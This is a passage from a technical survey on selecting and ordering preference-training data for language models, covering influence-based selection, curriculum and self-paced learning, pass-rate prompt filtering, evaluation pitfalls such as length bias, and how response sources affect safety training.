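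### Training a selector on the model's feedback

Another way to reduce the computation is to measure the model's reaction to a small sample of the data and train a second model to predict its reaction to the rest. *Data-DPO* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this to select SFT examples, not preference pairs, despite its name.

One method groups the examples by topic and takes a varied 5% from each group. It gives the target model a temporary update on a batch of 1,024 of these examples, records how much the model's loss on each one falls, and undoes the update. After 16 rounds, it compares the examples in pairs, labels the one with the larger fall in loss as "chosen", and trains a small network on these comparisons with a loss like DPO's. The network then scores the whole dataset, and the method selects examples by the sum of this score, a quality rating from another model, and a bonus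 for being different from the examples already selected.

Both test datasets consist of visual instructions, in which a model answers questions about images. The table shows average benchmark scores as a percentage of the score from training on the full dataset.

| Dataset and target model | Selection | 5% of data | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-Flan, LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Random | 93.0 | 95.3 | 93.8 |
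| Vision-Flan, LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Data-DPO | 100.8 | 102.6 | 102.7 |
| LLaVA-CoT, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Data-DPO | 102.7 | 103.9 | 101.3 |

Data-DPO outperformed the other methods in every setting except LLaVA-CoT with 15% of the data, where EL2N, an older method that uses a proxy model's losses, scored 102.5. Selecting data for LLaVA-CoT took about 19 GPU hours.

The feedback from the target model contributed less than these results suggest. On 10% of Vision-Flan, selecting by that feedback alone scored 92.3, worse than random selection. Selecting by quality and variety scored 100.2, and adding the feedback raised this to 102.6. The feedback measures how quickly the model learns an example, not whether learning it improves the model's other answers, so using it alone favors a narrow set of easy examples. Influence avoids this problem by measuring each example's effect on a validation set.

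The feedback also went out of date quickly. When Sun and colleagues measured it on a copy of the model that had already trained on a random 5% of the data, the result with a 5% selection fell from 100.8 to 93.2. The combined rule for preference pairs still works, even though it scores the data with a model that has already trained on all of it for one pass. But that method also uses far more of the data for training, and in Data-DPO the drop was only one point with a 15% selection.

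### What the validation set decides

Influence measures whether a training pair helps with the validation set, so it depends on which validation set is chosen. In the two-parameter example, the training pair helped model A when the validation set had one pair about accuracy and one about detail. If the validation set had three pairs about accuracy and one about detail, the same pair's influence on the same model would change from 0.084 to −0.056.

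Zhang and colleagues set aside a fifth of their UltraFeedback pairs for validation. This works if the goal is to do well by GPT-4's standards, since GPT-4 scored the responses in that dataset, but it can't correct a bias that the training and validation labels share. Using the validation pairs to select training data raised Llama's win rate from 77.6% to 84.0%, while adding them to the training set lowered it to 75.2%.

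The validation labels apparently don't have to be very accurate. When the researchers reversed a random 40% of them, Llama still reached 79.0% and Qwen 63.9%, both better than training on all the pairs. But this is weak evidence that the rule can handle bad validation data, for two reasons. Random errors mostly cancel out, so the average push is about a fifth as strong but points in roughly the same direction. The rule also cuts 10% of pairs from each end of the loss-difference ranking, so even reversing every label, which would roughly reverse the ranking, would leave much the same pairs. Systematic errors, such as labels that consistently favor longer responses, don't cancel out and would change the direction.

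Adding 10,000 pairs from either of two other datasets to the validation set made little difference, so choosing validation pairs carefully probably matters more than collecting many. They should cover the tasks the model will face, in similar proportions, with labels from the most trusted source available. Less common skills may need their own validation sets and separate scores, because an average gradient can hide the harm a training pair does to math if the pair also helps with conversation. The final test needs different prompts, because the training pairs were selected to suit the validation set. It should also assess the model's responses, since influence predicts only the loss on validation pairs, and a lower DPO loss doesn't reliably mean better responses.

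## Ordering examples and renewing them during training

The influence of a pair changes as the model learns, so a developer must decide when to use each pair as well as whether to use it. Starting with easy pairs and moving on to harder ones is a common idea, but it has had mixed results. Leaving out the hardest pairs has usually helped more than saving them for last. Whatever the order, scores based on the starting model become less accurate as training changes the model.

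### Curricula planned in advance

Curriculum learning presents examples in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, define a curriculum as a sequence of training distributions. If $P(z)$ is the distribution of examples that the model should eventually learn from, the distribution at stage $s$ is

$$Q_s(z) \propto W_s(z)\,P(z),$$

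where $W_s(z)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. Easy examples have the highest weights at first. From one stage to the next, no weight may fall and the examples must become more varied. At the last stage every weight is 1, so a curriculum in this sense delays hard examples but doesn't drop them.

In one experiment, Bengio and colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart in small images. They also made an easier set of only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The network did best when it spent half of the 256 allowed passes on the easy set before switching to the full variety. Mixing the two sets from the start gave significantly worse results, so the benefit didn't come only from the additional images. Training on the easy set alone worked poorly.

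In another experiment, they trained a linear classifier on 50 examples from two overlapping classes, without ordering the examples. Its error fell from 17.1% to 16.3% when they used only examples on the correct side of the best possible boundary. This gain came from leaving out misleading examples, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the boundary.

### Letting the learner's loss set the pace

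Bengio and colleagues knew which shapes were easy because they had designed both sets. A developer with 60,000 preference pairs has no such knowledge. In self-paced learning, which Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010) introduced in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, the learner's current loss decides which examples it trains on. Leaving aside a penalty on the size of the parameters, the learner minimizes

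$$\sum_i v_i L_i - \lambda \sum_i v_i,$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the learner uses the example and 0 if it doesn't. Using an example adds $L_i - \lambda$ to the total, so the best choice is to keep every example with a loss below $\lambda$. The table shows this for three examples with losses of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.4.

| $\lambda$ | Losses of the examples kept | Value of the objective |
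|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.8 − 2.0 = −1.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.2, 0.6, 1.4 | 2.2 − 4.5 = −2.3 |

At $\lambda = 0.5$, adding the second example would raise the objective from −0.3 to −0.2, so the learner leaves it out. The method alternates between choosing examples for the current model and training the model on them. Kumar, Packer and Koller set the first threshold so that more than half of the examples qualified, then raised it by 30% each round until the learner used every example.

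They tested the method on problems with hidden information, such as recognizing DNA sequences that bind to a protein without knowing where the binding pattern starts. For one of five proteins, the test error fell from 35.4% to 30.8%, because the standard algorithm had got stuck in a poor solution. For the other four, the error changed by at most 0.6 points. Training took about 1.6 times as long.

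With DPO, the threshold can't separate easy pairs from hard ones at the start of training. Every pair has a loss of 0.69, so $\lambda = 0.5$ keeps none of them and $\lambda = 0.7$ keeps them all. The model first has to train on all the pairs for a while, and what it learns during that time determines which pairs count as easy.

Self-paced learning can therefore reinforce an early mistake. Suppose the model has learned only that longer responses tend to be the chosen ones. Its margin is 1.1 when the longer response is chosen and −1.1 when the shorter one is, which gives losses of 0.29 and 1.39. With a threshold of $\lambda = 0.5$, the model trains only on pairs where the longer response is chosen, and its preference for length grows. If the margins reach 2 and −2, the losses become 0.13 and 2.13. A threshold of 1.5 would then exclude the pairs where the shorter response is chosen, though it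 would have admitted them at the start.

If $\lambda$ keeps rising, these pairs eventually return with a large weight in the gradient and can correct the mistake if enough training remains. If the developer stops raising $\lambda$ at 1.5, the model never trains on them again. Even when the final round includes all the examples, Kumar, Packer and Koller guarantee only a local minimum or a saddle point, which is no more than the standard algorithm guarantees.

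The rule protects the model from many wrong labels, but it also excludes pairs that would correct the model. *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning* (2015) notes that a fixed curriculum does not adjust to feedback from the learner, while self-paced learning cannot use prior knowledge and is prone to overfitting. A developer who suspects a length bias could combine the two approaches by applying a separate threshold to pairs in which the shorter response is chosen.

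### When order helped in image classification

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to find out when the order of training examples matters. They compared easy-first, hard-first and random orders. In all three, they began training on part of the dataset and added the rest over time, following one of 180 schedules.

With clean labels and the usual training time, the order of examples made no difference. Many schedules beat the average ordinary run, but with so many attempts, some would do so by luck. Wu and colleagues therefore trained 540 ordinary models, divided them into 180 groups of three, and used the best group as a baseline. No schedule was significantly better. A curriculum can also look better by luck when researchers try many versions and compare the best one with a single run of DPO.

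Starting with easy examples helped both when training was very short (1,760 or 352 steps instead of 17,600) and when the researchers had randomized 20% to 80% of the labels. But when 20% or 60% of the examples had randomized labels, the best schedules never used those examples.

Preference training often resembles both situations, since it tends to be short and its labels are noisy. An easy-first order might therefore help with preference pairs, partly by keeping bad pairs out. This is only an analogy, and Wu and colleagues warn against generalizing to very different tasks.

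### Curricula for preference pairs

Pattnaik and colleagues applied curriculum learning to DPO in 2024 with a method called Curri-DPO, or Curry-DPO. For each prompt, a judge ranks four responses from best to worst. The best response is the chosen one in three pairs. The rejected one is the worst response in the easy pair, the third-best in the medium pair and the second-best in the hard pair. A pair is harder when its two responses are closer in quality. The model trains on all the easy pairs, then the medium ones, then the hard ones. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model.

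Replacing the reference model affects training separately from the order of the pairs. Suppose training on the easy pairs has given a medium pair a margin of 4. With the old reference model, $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.018, so the pair would have almost no effect. With the new one, the margin resets to zero and $\sigma(-m)$ rises to 0.5, about 28 times as high. The KL penalty is also measured from the new reference model, which lets the model move further from its SFT version. An improvement over ordinary DPO could therefore come from the new reference models rather than the order.

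Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, point out that one prompt's easy pair may be harder than another prompt's hard pair. To rank all pairs on one scale, they sample a response $\hat y$ from the starting model and measure how similar it is to each response in the pair:

$$\cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y_w}) - \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y_l}).$$

Here $e$ is a vector that a small model produces to represent the meaning of a text. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.5, the score is 0.3 and the pair is relatively easy. If they are 0.4 and 0.7, the score is −0.3 and the pair is hard.

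Their method, Staged-Competence, divides the ranked pairs into three buckets and replaces the reference model between stages, as Curri-DPO does. Within each stage, it also adds pairs gradually. At step $t$ of $T$, the model can train only on the easiest share $c(t)$ of the bucket, where

$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1 - c_0^2)\,t/T + c_0^2}.$$

If the initial share $c_0$ is 0.1, about half of the bucket is available after a quarter of the stage.

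This schedule also partly filters out the hardest pairs. If each step samples evenly from the available pairs, a pair at position $d$ in the bucket, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, appears about $2(1 - d)$ times as often as it would with ordinary shuffling. The hardest tenth of each bucket therefore gets only about a tenth of its usual share of the training.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav trained three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, using versions without their built-in safety training. Compared with ordinary DPO, Staged-Competence lowered the rate of harmful responses on unfamiliar safety benchmarks by 13.6 percentage points and the success rate of five jailbreak attacks by 16.5 points. These figures are averages over three runs of each model. The method also matched ordinary DPO while using 75% of the data.

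Wrong labels probably don't explain much of this gain, because the researchers had first cleaned the data, keeping only pairs in which GPT-4o-mini judged the chosen response safe and the rejected one unsafe. Before this filtering, 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, one of their two sources, were unsafe.

The new reference models may explain more of the gain. During training, the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses jumped whenever the reference model changed. A harder bucket also began at those points, so either change, or both, could have caused the jumps. The comparison included Curri-DPO and an easy-to-hard order with a fixed reference model. Adding a run with new reference models and randomly filled buckets would show how much the order adds.

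For general helpfulness, ordering made little difference in two direct tests. The first is Gao and colleagues' comparison of sorted and shuffled pairs. In the second, *On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT on pairs of its own responses, with the prompts ordered from easy to hard. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 33.8, against 34.4 for a random order. Removing the hardest 30% of prompts raised it to 36.9.

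These results suggest that a developer should first decide which pairs to exclude, and then optionally experiment with the order of the rest. They don't contradict the safety experiment, which used five passes per stage, changed the reference model and measured resistance to attacks.

### Why a selection goes stale

A selection reflects the model at the time it scored the pairs, so it can become outdated as training continues. Suppose a developer trains a model briefly and then keeps pairs with a margin between 0 and 1, because the model is starting to learn them. One selected pair has a margin of 0.8, and one excluded pair has a margin of −0.2. After another pass, the first pair may have reached 4 and have almost no effect on training. The second may have risen to 0.5 because the model learned something relevant from other pairs, so it now meets the developer's rule but isn't in the dataset.

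Responses also become off-policy as the model trains, even if an earlier version of the model wrote them. If the starting model gave its own response an average log-probability of −0.7 per token and the trained model gives it −1.5, the typical token probability has fallen from 50% to 22%.

How a model is trained also affects which examples it finds difficult. When Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on hard images first, the resulting difficulty ranking correlated much less with the usual one. In the Data-DPO experiments on visual instructions, training on a random 5% of the data was enough to make the model's feedback less useful for selecting data.

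Pang and colleagues measure difficulty with ratings that come with the dataset. These ratings need no extra computation and don't become outdated as the model changes, but they can't show which pairs the model has already learned. Staged-Competence uses the model's own responses but ranks the pairs only once, so by the third stage the ranking is based on the model from two stages earlier.

### Rescoring and resampling

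The simplest way to renew a selection is to recalculate the scores at the end of each pass or round. A more thorough way is to sample new responses and build new pairs. The table gives rough estimates of the computation for 60,000 pairs, in units of one training pass over all of them. The estimates again count a forward pass as a third of a training pass, and assume that the developer has stored the reference model's log-probabilities.

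| What the developer renews | Work required | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward margins | One forward pass over the pairs | 0.33 units |
| Held-out losses | Training two auxiliary models on half the pairs each, then a forward pass | 1.33 units |
| Responses and labels | Sampling and scoring five responses per prompt | 300,000 new responses |

The time needed to compute influence scores varies much more. For the 1B model that Zhang and colleagues timed, renewing the scores of 60,000 pairs three times would take more than nine days with exact influence. It would take about three hours with their two faster substitutes, not counting the time to train the auxiliary model.

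Renewed scores aren't always better, because a model can memorize its training data, and its loss then no longer shows which examples are difficult. Wu and colleagues saw this in one of their networks after 180 passes. Zhang and colleagues compared the preference pairs selected by implicit reward margin with those selected by exact influence. On Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap fell from 0.70 after one pass to 0.60 after two, which may be no better than chance. Scores from a model that hasn't trained on the pair avoid this problem, which is an argument for held-out losses even though they take more compute.

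A developer can also check whether renewal is necessary by setting aside 1,000 random pairs from the original dataset, including some that the filter removed, and rescoring them several times during training. This takes a sixtieth of the computation needed to rescore everything. The old selection is probably still good enough unless many pairs have crossed the cut-off, in which case the rest should be rescored. Generating new responses takes more work than rescoring, but it is worthwhile when the model has become unlikely to produce the old responses or no longer makes the mistakes they contain.

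### Choosing prompts by pass rate

When a developer samples new responses, the choice of prompts determines how much the model can learn from those responses. For tasks with an automatic check, a useful measure is a prompt's pass rate $p$, the probability that the current model answers it correctly.

Suppose a correct response earns a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0. In group-relative reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, the average reward of a large group is close to $p$. A correct response is then $1 - p$ above the average and an incorrect one $p$ below it. Weighting the gradients by these differences gives an expected update of

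$$p(1-p)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \mid \text{pass}\big) - \mathbb{E}\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \mid \text{fail}\big)\Big).$$

The part in large brackets is the difference between the average gradients of correct and incorrect responses, much like the difference between the two responses in DPO. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the reward, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero when the model always passes or always fails.

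The responses in a real group can also all pass or all fail by chance, and the model then learns nothing from them. The table compares two prompts with eight responses per group.

| | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| Signal, $p(1-p)$ | 0.25 | 0.0475 |
| Groups that all pass or all fail | 0.8% | 66% |
| Responses needed for 100 useful groups | About 810 | About 2,380 |

The harder prompt has about a fifth of the easier prompt's signal. GRPO usually also divides the differences by the group's standard deviation, which makes the signal roughly proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in large groups. The harder prompt then has a little under half of the easier prompt's signal. The division can't help when every response in a group fails.

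In DPO, by contrast, a pair starts with the same weight whether the model passes half the time or rarely, so the pass rate $p$ mainly affects how many pairs the developer gets. Two random responses include one pass and one failure with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 50% for the first prompt and 9.5% for the second.

Pass rates quickly become outdated because training is meant to change them. If training raises a prompt's pass rate from 0.05 to 0.5 and then to 0.95, its signal rises from 0.0475 to 0.25 and then falls back to 0.0475. A filter that runs only once, before training, might remove this prompt just before it becomes useful. A better filter skips groups with identical rewards but keeps their prompts in a pool and retests some each round.

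Eight responses also give only a rough estimate of the pass rate. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.2 produces eight failures 17% of the time. A pass rate near 0.5 isn't always a good sign, since a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will pass half of them. If every response keeps failing, the developer should check the reference answer before concluding that the prompt is too hard. If the answer is correct, hints or easier versions of the task can help the model succeed for the first time.

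### Difficult prompts without a right answer

Most prompts in a general preference dataset have no automatic check for whether a response is correct, so Xiao and colleagues measure a prompt's difficulty by the average score a reward model gives ten responses from the model being trained. If the rewards were pass-or-fail, this average would be the estimated pass rate.

They ranked the prompts in UltraFeedback by difficulty and trained models on pairs from either the hardest quarter or an equal number of easier prompts. They built the pairs in the usual way, from the best and worst of five responses. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The results for easier prompts are averages over three random selections.

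| Training prompts | Tulu-3-8B-SFT | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 17.6 | 23.8 |
| Hardest quarter | 24.2 | 26.0 | 34.3 |
| Easier prompts | 29.5 | 28.6 | 34.8 |

The hard prompts still improved every model, but the first two gained less from them. Removing hard prompts from the full dataset also helped these two models. For the results in the next table, the researchers removed 30% of the prompts for Tulu and 50% for Mistral.

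| Training prompts | Tulu, AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.4 | 39.2 | 29.2 | 20.1 |
| Random prompts removed | 33.5 | 36.2 | 29.3 | 19.3 |
| Hardest prompts removed | 36.9 | 39.8 | 31.0 | 20.6 |

The gains over the full dataset are about two points on AlpacaEval 2 but only half a point on Arena-Hard. For Tulu, 30% was the best of several shares of the data tested on AlpacaEval 2, so that score may be somewhat optimistic. The method also shortens training, although sampling ten responses per prompt to measure difficulty takes up some of the time saved. A developer who has already sampled five responses to build pairs could measure difficulty by averaging their scores, without sampling more.

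Xiao and colleagues consider ten responses enough because the distribution of average scores barely changed with twenty. They also cite a statistical test with a p-value below 0.05, but that is evidence that the two distributions differ. With more than 60,000 prompts, even a trivial difference would be significant, so the test provides little evidence either way. For ten responses to be enough for filtering, the same prompts must fall below the cut-off as with twenty.

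A bigger concern is that reward-model scores may not be comparable across prompts. Training on comparisons constrains only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt would leave the model's predicted preferences unchanged but move that prompt far up the ranking. A low average score might therefore reflect the type of prompt rather than its difficulty. Two reward models gave similar rankings, which suggests that the scores measure something consistent, though both models could have the same biases.

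Xiao and colleagues also tried to make the hard prompts useful by giving them better chosen responses. Taking the best of 20 responses for the hardest 20% or 40% of prompts didn't help Tulu. Using Llama-3-70B-Instruct's responses for the hardest 20% didn't help either, and using them for the hardest 40% lowered the win rate from 34.4 to 26.1. The researchers conclude that the model's capacity is the limit. But in the pairs with Llama responses, Llama always wrote the chosen response and Tulu always wrote the rejected one, so Tulu could have learned to imitate the larger model's style, and its responses did become about 27% longer.

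If capacity is the limit, it must depend on more than size. Tulu-3-8B-SFT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have the same number of parameters and the same base model, yet only Tulu did worse with the hard prompts. The main difference is how much training each had already received. The two models' difficulty rankings also matched only partly, with a rank correlation of 0.68. A developer who leaves the hardest prompts out of an SFT model's first round of preference training should therefore save them and score them again afterward, when some may no longer be too hard for the model.

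## Checking what the model learned and what the selection left out

Training may lower the loss without improving the model's behavior, even if the developer selected and ordered the pairs carefully. To check for this, the developer can measure ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, sample responses to new prompts, compare response lengths and use a second judge, though each of these checks misses something. The developer also needs to look at the discarded pairs, since the model couldn't learn from them.

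### Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs

Ranking accuracy is cheap to measure because it needs no new responses. But it tests the model on responses that it might never write.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that accuracy on fixed pairs can't measure how good a generative model is. They prove that an evaluation must be a form of win rate if it rises with the probability that people prefer the model's response and weights each response by how often the model writes it.

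Suppose a model answers a prompt with response A 90% of the time and response B 10% of the time. People prefer A to a baseline's answer in 40% of comparisons and B in 80%, so the model's win rate is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 44%. If B is labeled better than a third response C in a held-out pair, and the model is more likely to write B than C, its accuracy on that pair is 100% even though it usually writes A.

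Ranking accuracy and win rate can even move in opposite directions. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO, both rose at first, but as the model moved away from the reference model, win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on held-out pairs was also still falling, so it didn't reveal the drop in win rate.

Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe an extreme case. They used DPO to try to teach an earlier version of their small Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. Accuracy on the training pairs reached about 100%, with an average margin of 1.03. With $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen refusals had gained 8.5 in log-probability, which made them about 5,000 times as likely. Yet the model refused none of 16 held-out requests. The refusals had probably started out so unlikely that even this increase wasn't enough for the model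 to produce them. This wasn't likelihood displacement, since the chosen responses had become more likely.

The test was small. A model that refused 15% of such requests would still have a 7% chance of refusing none of the 16.

### New prompts and response length

Sampling responses to new prompts would have exposed this failure. The prompts should include cases where the trained behavior would be wrong. For the next version of Manacá, Menezes and colleagues used SFT on refusals instead of DPO. One resulting model refused all 16 harmful test requests but also half of the 34 requests it should have answered. The final model, trained with more general examples, refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 legitimate ones.

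New prompts from the same source as the training data may be too similar to that data to test what the model learned. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports that models trained with standard safety SFT lost an average of 12.83 points when the prompt format changed. A test set should therefore include prompts from other sources and in other formats.

A win rate can also hide harm, so accuracy and safety need their own tests. In medical answers, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the responses people preferred were longer and tended to score worse on safety-critical qualities.

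Length affects human judges as well as language models. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators preferred the better of two answers in 70.3% of comparisons when it was usually the longer one. After the researchers reversed the difference in length, the rate fell to 43.7%. The midpoint, 57%, is a rough estimate of the win rate at equal length. The drop doesn't prove that the annotators were biased, because a shorter answer may leave out something useful. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a language-model judge picked the longer response in 68.7% of the comparisons that people called a tie but the judge didn't.

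A developer should report average length next to the raw and length-controlled win rates. But controlling for length won't show whether the model learned other shortcuts, such as sounding more confident. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that suppressing one bias often pushes training toward another. It also cites work in which balancing response lengths in reward-model data more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted a longer answer.

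Response lengths in the selected pairs are worth checking before training. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) selected pairs for a reward model from 155,577 human comparisons. When they kept the top 10% by TracIn, an influence method, the chosen response was the shorter one in 80.6% of pairs, compared with 39.9% in a random selection. The reward model trained on these pairs had a test loss of 1.739, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by guessing. With 90% of the pairs, the loss was 0.643. All runs had the same number of training steps, so a shorter run doesn't explain the failure. The researchers don't claim that length caused it. Selection can also skew overall length. The pairs Qi and colleagues selected for difficulty were much longer than the dataset's average.

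### A judge that took no part in the selection

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model had learned the preferences of the judges that selected its training data, and separately measured how good its responses were. The researchers sampled 54,236 responses from Mistral-7B-Instruct and had three copies of Qwen3-8B rate them for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness. They kept the 1,871 responses whose ratings were clearly good or clearly bad, and trained the model on them with KTO, a method related to DPO that uses single labeled responses instead of pairs.

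| Training data | Agreement with the Qwen labels | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.41 |
| Random 1,871 responses | 78.3 | 7.10 |
| Selected 1,871 responses | 90.7 | 7.50 |

The middle column uses the models' log-probabilities to measure how well training fit the Qwen judges' labels. Even the random subset did well on this measure, but it made the model worse on MT-Bench, which GPT-4o scored. The selected data did better on both measures. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 also preferred the resulting model to one trained with SimPO, by 23.3 and 24.1 points after subtracting losses from wins. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, the selected data gave 89.5% agreement while the MT-Bench score fell from 7.85 to 7.80.

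The second judge should come from a different family than the models that generated the data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favor models trained on text from a generator related to the judge, especially on subjective questions. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) makes a clean comparison by keeping the responses fixed and changing only the judge.

Two unrelated judges can still share a bias. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B both favored longer responses considerably more than people did. A judge may also skip the items that matter most. Menezes and colleagues found that their judge refused to score two of six safety questions, whatever the answer, so their earlier reports had averaged only the other four without disclosing the omission. Having people read a sample of responses guards against both problems.

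### Whose responses make a model safer

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested whether stronger models' responses help with safety training. They gave the same SFT on general and safety data to six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They then trained each model with DPO on 10,000 pairs, varying only the source of the responses.

With general prompts from UltraFeedback, changing the source changed each model's average score on five benchmarks by no more than about two points. With prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the differences were large. The researchers gave each trained model 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a 5 counted as a failure. A second test counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a failure. The table shows failure rates averaged over the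 six models.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | GPT-4o's rating | Range across models | Phrase test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 14.3 | 1–29 | 54.2 |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | 22.2 | 4–39 | 36.3 |
| Dataset's | Dataset's | 25.7 | 4–41 | 73.7 |
| Best from the six trained models | Worst from the six | 28.3 | 3–45 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4o's | Model's own | 53.8 | 30–66 | 77.3 |
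| A larger model's | Model's own | 54.8 | 33–69 | 85.0 |
| Dataset's | Model's own | 56.5 | 31–69 | 85.7 |

Every model was safest, as rated by GPT-4o, after training on its own responses, from which a reward model picked the best and worst. The result also held with prompts from a second safety dataset. Judge bias probably doesn't explain it, since GPT-4o gave poor ratings to the models trained on GPT-4o's responses.

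The advantage over the pool of 11 models is less certain. For three of the six models it was only two or three points, too little to mean much with 100 requests. On the phrase test, the pool did better for five models and tied for the sixth. That test can miss refusals with unusual wording, but the disagreement shows how much the ranking depends on the measure.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results in the last three rows to how easily a model can tell chosen from rejected responses. They trained a linear classifier to separate the two. It separated GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, but when both responses came from the model, their scores overlapped. DPO loss on the GPT-4o pairs fell almost to zero within the first few steps. Across all models and datasets, failures were lowest when chosen and rejected responses were moderately easy to separate. The researchers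 conclude that models learn superficial cues when separation is too easy and get too weak a signal when it is too hard.

However, unlike the style-only classifier of Curci and colleagues, this classifier could use the content of the responses, and a refusal should be easy to tell apart from a harmful answer. The researchers also tried to remove three possible cues from the pairs in the last row, using a model with a failure rate of 51%. The failure rate was 49% after matching average length, 60% after removing formatting artifacts, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equal relevance. None of these changes clearly helped, so the superficial cue, if there is one, remains unidentified.

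A simpler possible explanation is that nobody checked whether the chosen responses in the last three rows were safer than the model's own. The models had already been through safety SFT, so some of the rejected responses were probably good refusals, and training would have pushed the models away from them. By contrast, a reward model compared the responses in the first two rows and the fourth. The full table of safety results has no row for the models before DPO, so it doesn't show whether the bad pairs made the models less safe or only failed to make them safer.

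The likelihood of the responses may matter too. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two kinds of chosen refusals. Refusals written by people had high perplexity under the SFT model, and training on them made the model refuse too often and forget other skills. Training on refusals that the model wrote itself, with the help of a system prompt, didn't have these effects. The comparison is cleaner because both kinds of chosen response were refusals, although refusing too often is the opposite of the failure in *More is Less*.

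### What the filter removes

A difficulty filter can remove not only mislabeled and ambiguous pairs but also pairs about rare topics, questions people disagree on, or things the model is especially bad at.

Some prompts are lost before filtering starts. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) samples several responses to each prompt and discards the prompt if none is safe. With eight samples, a prompt is discarded 43% of the time if each response has a 10% chance of being safe, so the prompts on which the model most needs training are the most likely to be lost. Using a system prompt to help the model write a refusal, as in the Index report, could recover them.

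There is little direct evidence on what difficulty filters do to safety topics or minority preferences. Studies of other filters suggest that the risk is real:

- *WorldPM* (2025) examined forum preferences that a large reward model had filtered out. The dropped pairs could teach a model about as much as the kept ones, but in the opposite direction. The researchers conclude that the dropped pairs express real preferences and aren't just noise. Consistent labeling errors could produce the same pattern, though.
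- Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, trained models on ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using the majority vote, and about six times as much as using only unanimous ratings. Raters disagreed about 85.3% of the responses, so requiring unanimity also leaves far less data, which may explain part of the difference.
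- In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), 20 participants rated responses separately instead of picking a winner, and found 625 of 963 acceptable. A forced choice between two acceptable responses would have marked one of them as worse.

A model can learn to handle a topic safely even when its training data leaves that topic out. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) describes safety training that excluded all examples about one demographic group. The model still improved on harmful prompts about that group, handling 73% of them safely, up from 32%. This was a 1B-parameter model, and the excluded topic was closely related to the others.

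Simple measures of coverage can also be misleading. Yao and colleagues sorted their prompts into 200 topics and found that the selected data still covered 184, compared with 187 for a random subset of the same size. But a topic counts as covered even if only one example is left. The model's MT-Bench math score fell from 6.45 to 5.70, though filtering may not have caused this, since ordinary DPO lowered the score further, to 4.70.

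A developer who wants to preserve minority preferences can reverse the usual filter, as *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does. It keeps only the pairs on which a general reward model disagrees with the minority group, which leaves a third to a half of the data. This rule would work poorly on data with many wrong labels. Individual annotators' votes help distinguish disagreement from error, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends publishing them. A developer can also give pairs different weights instead of discarding any. Driss and colleagues reached a test loss of 0.578 by learning weights for all their data, compared with 0.619 for the best selection.

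### Narrowing when a model trains on its own responses

Training on a model's own responses can also reduce variety, because preference training amplifies small preferences. Suppose a model writes in two styles equally often, and the judge prefers the first in 55% of comparisons. At the optimum of DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of the first style are $(0.55/0.45)^{10} \approx 7.4$, so the model uses it 88% of the time. If the developer then uses this model as the reference and repeats the process, the share rises to 98%. Real training shifts the model less, but in the same direction.

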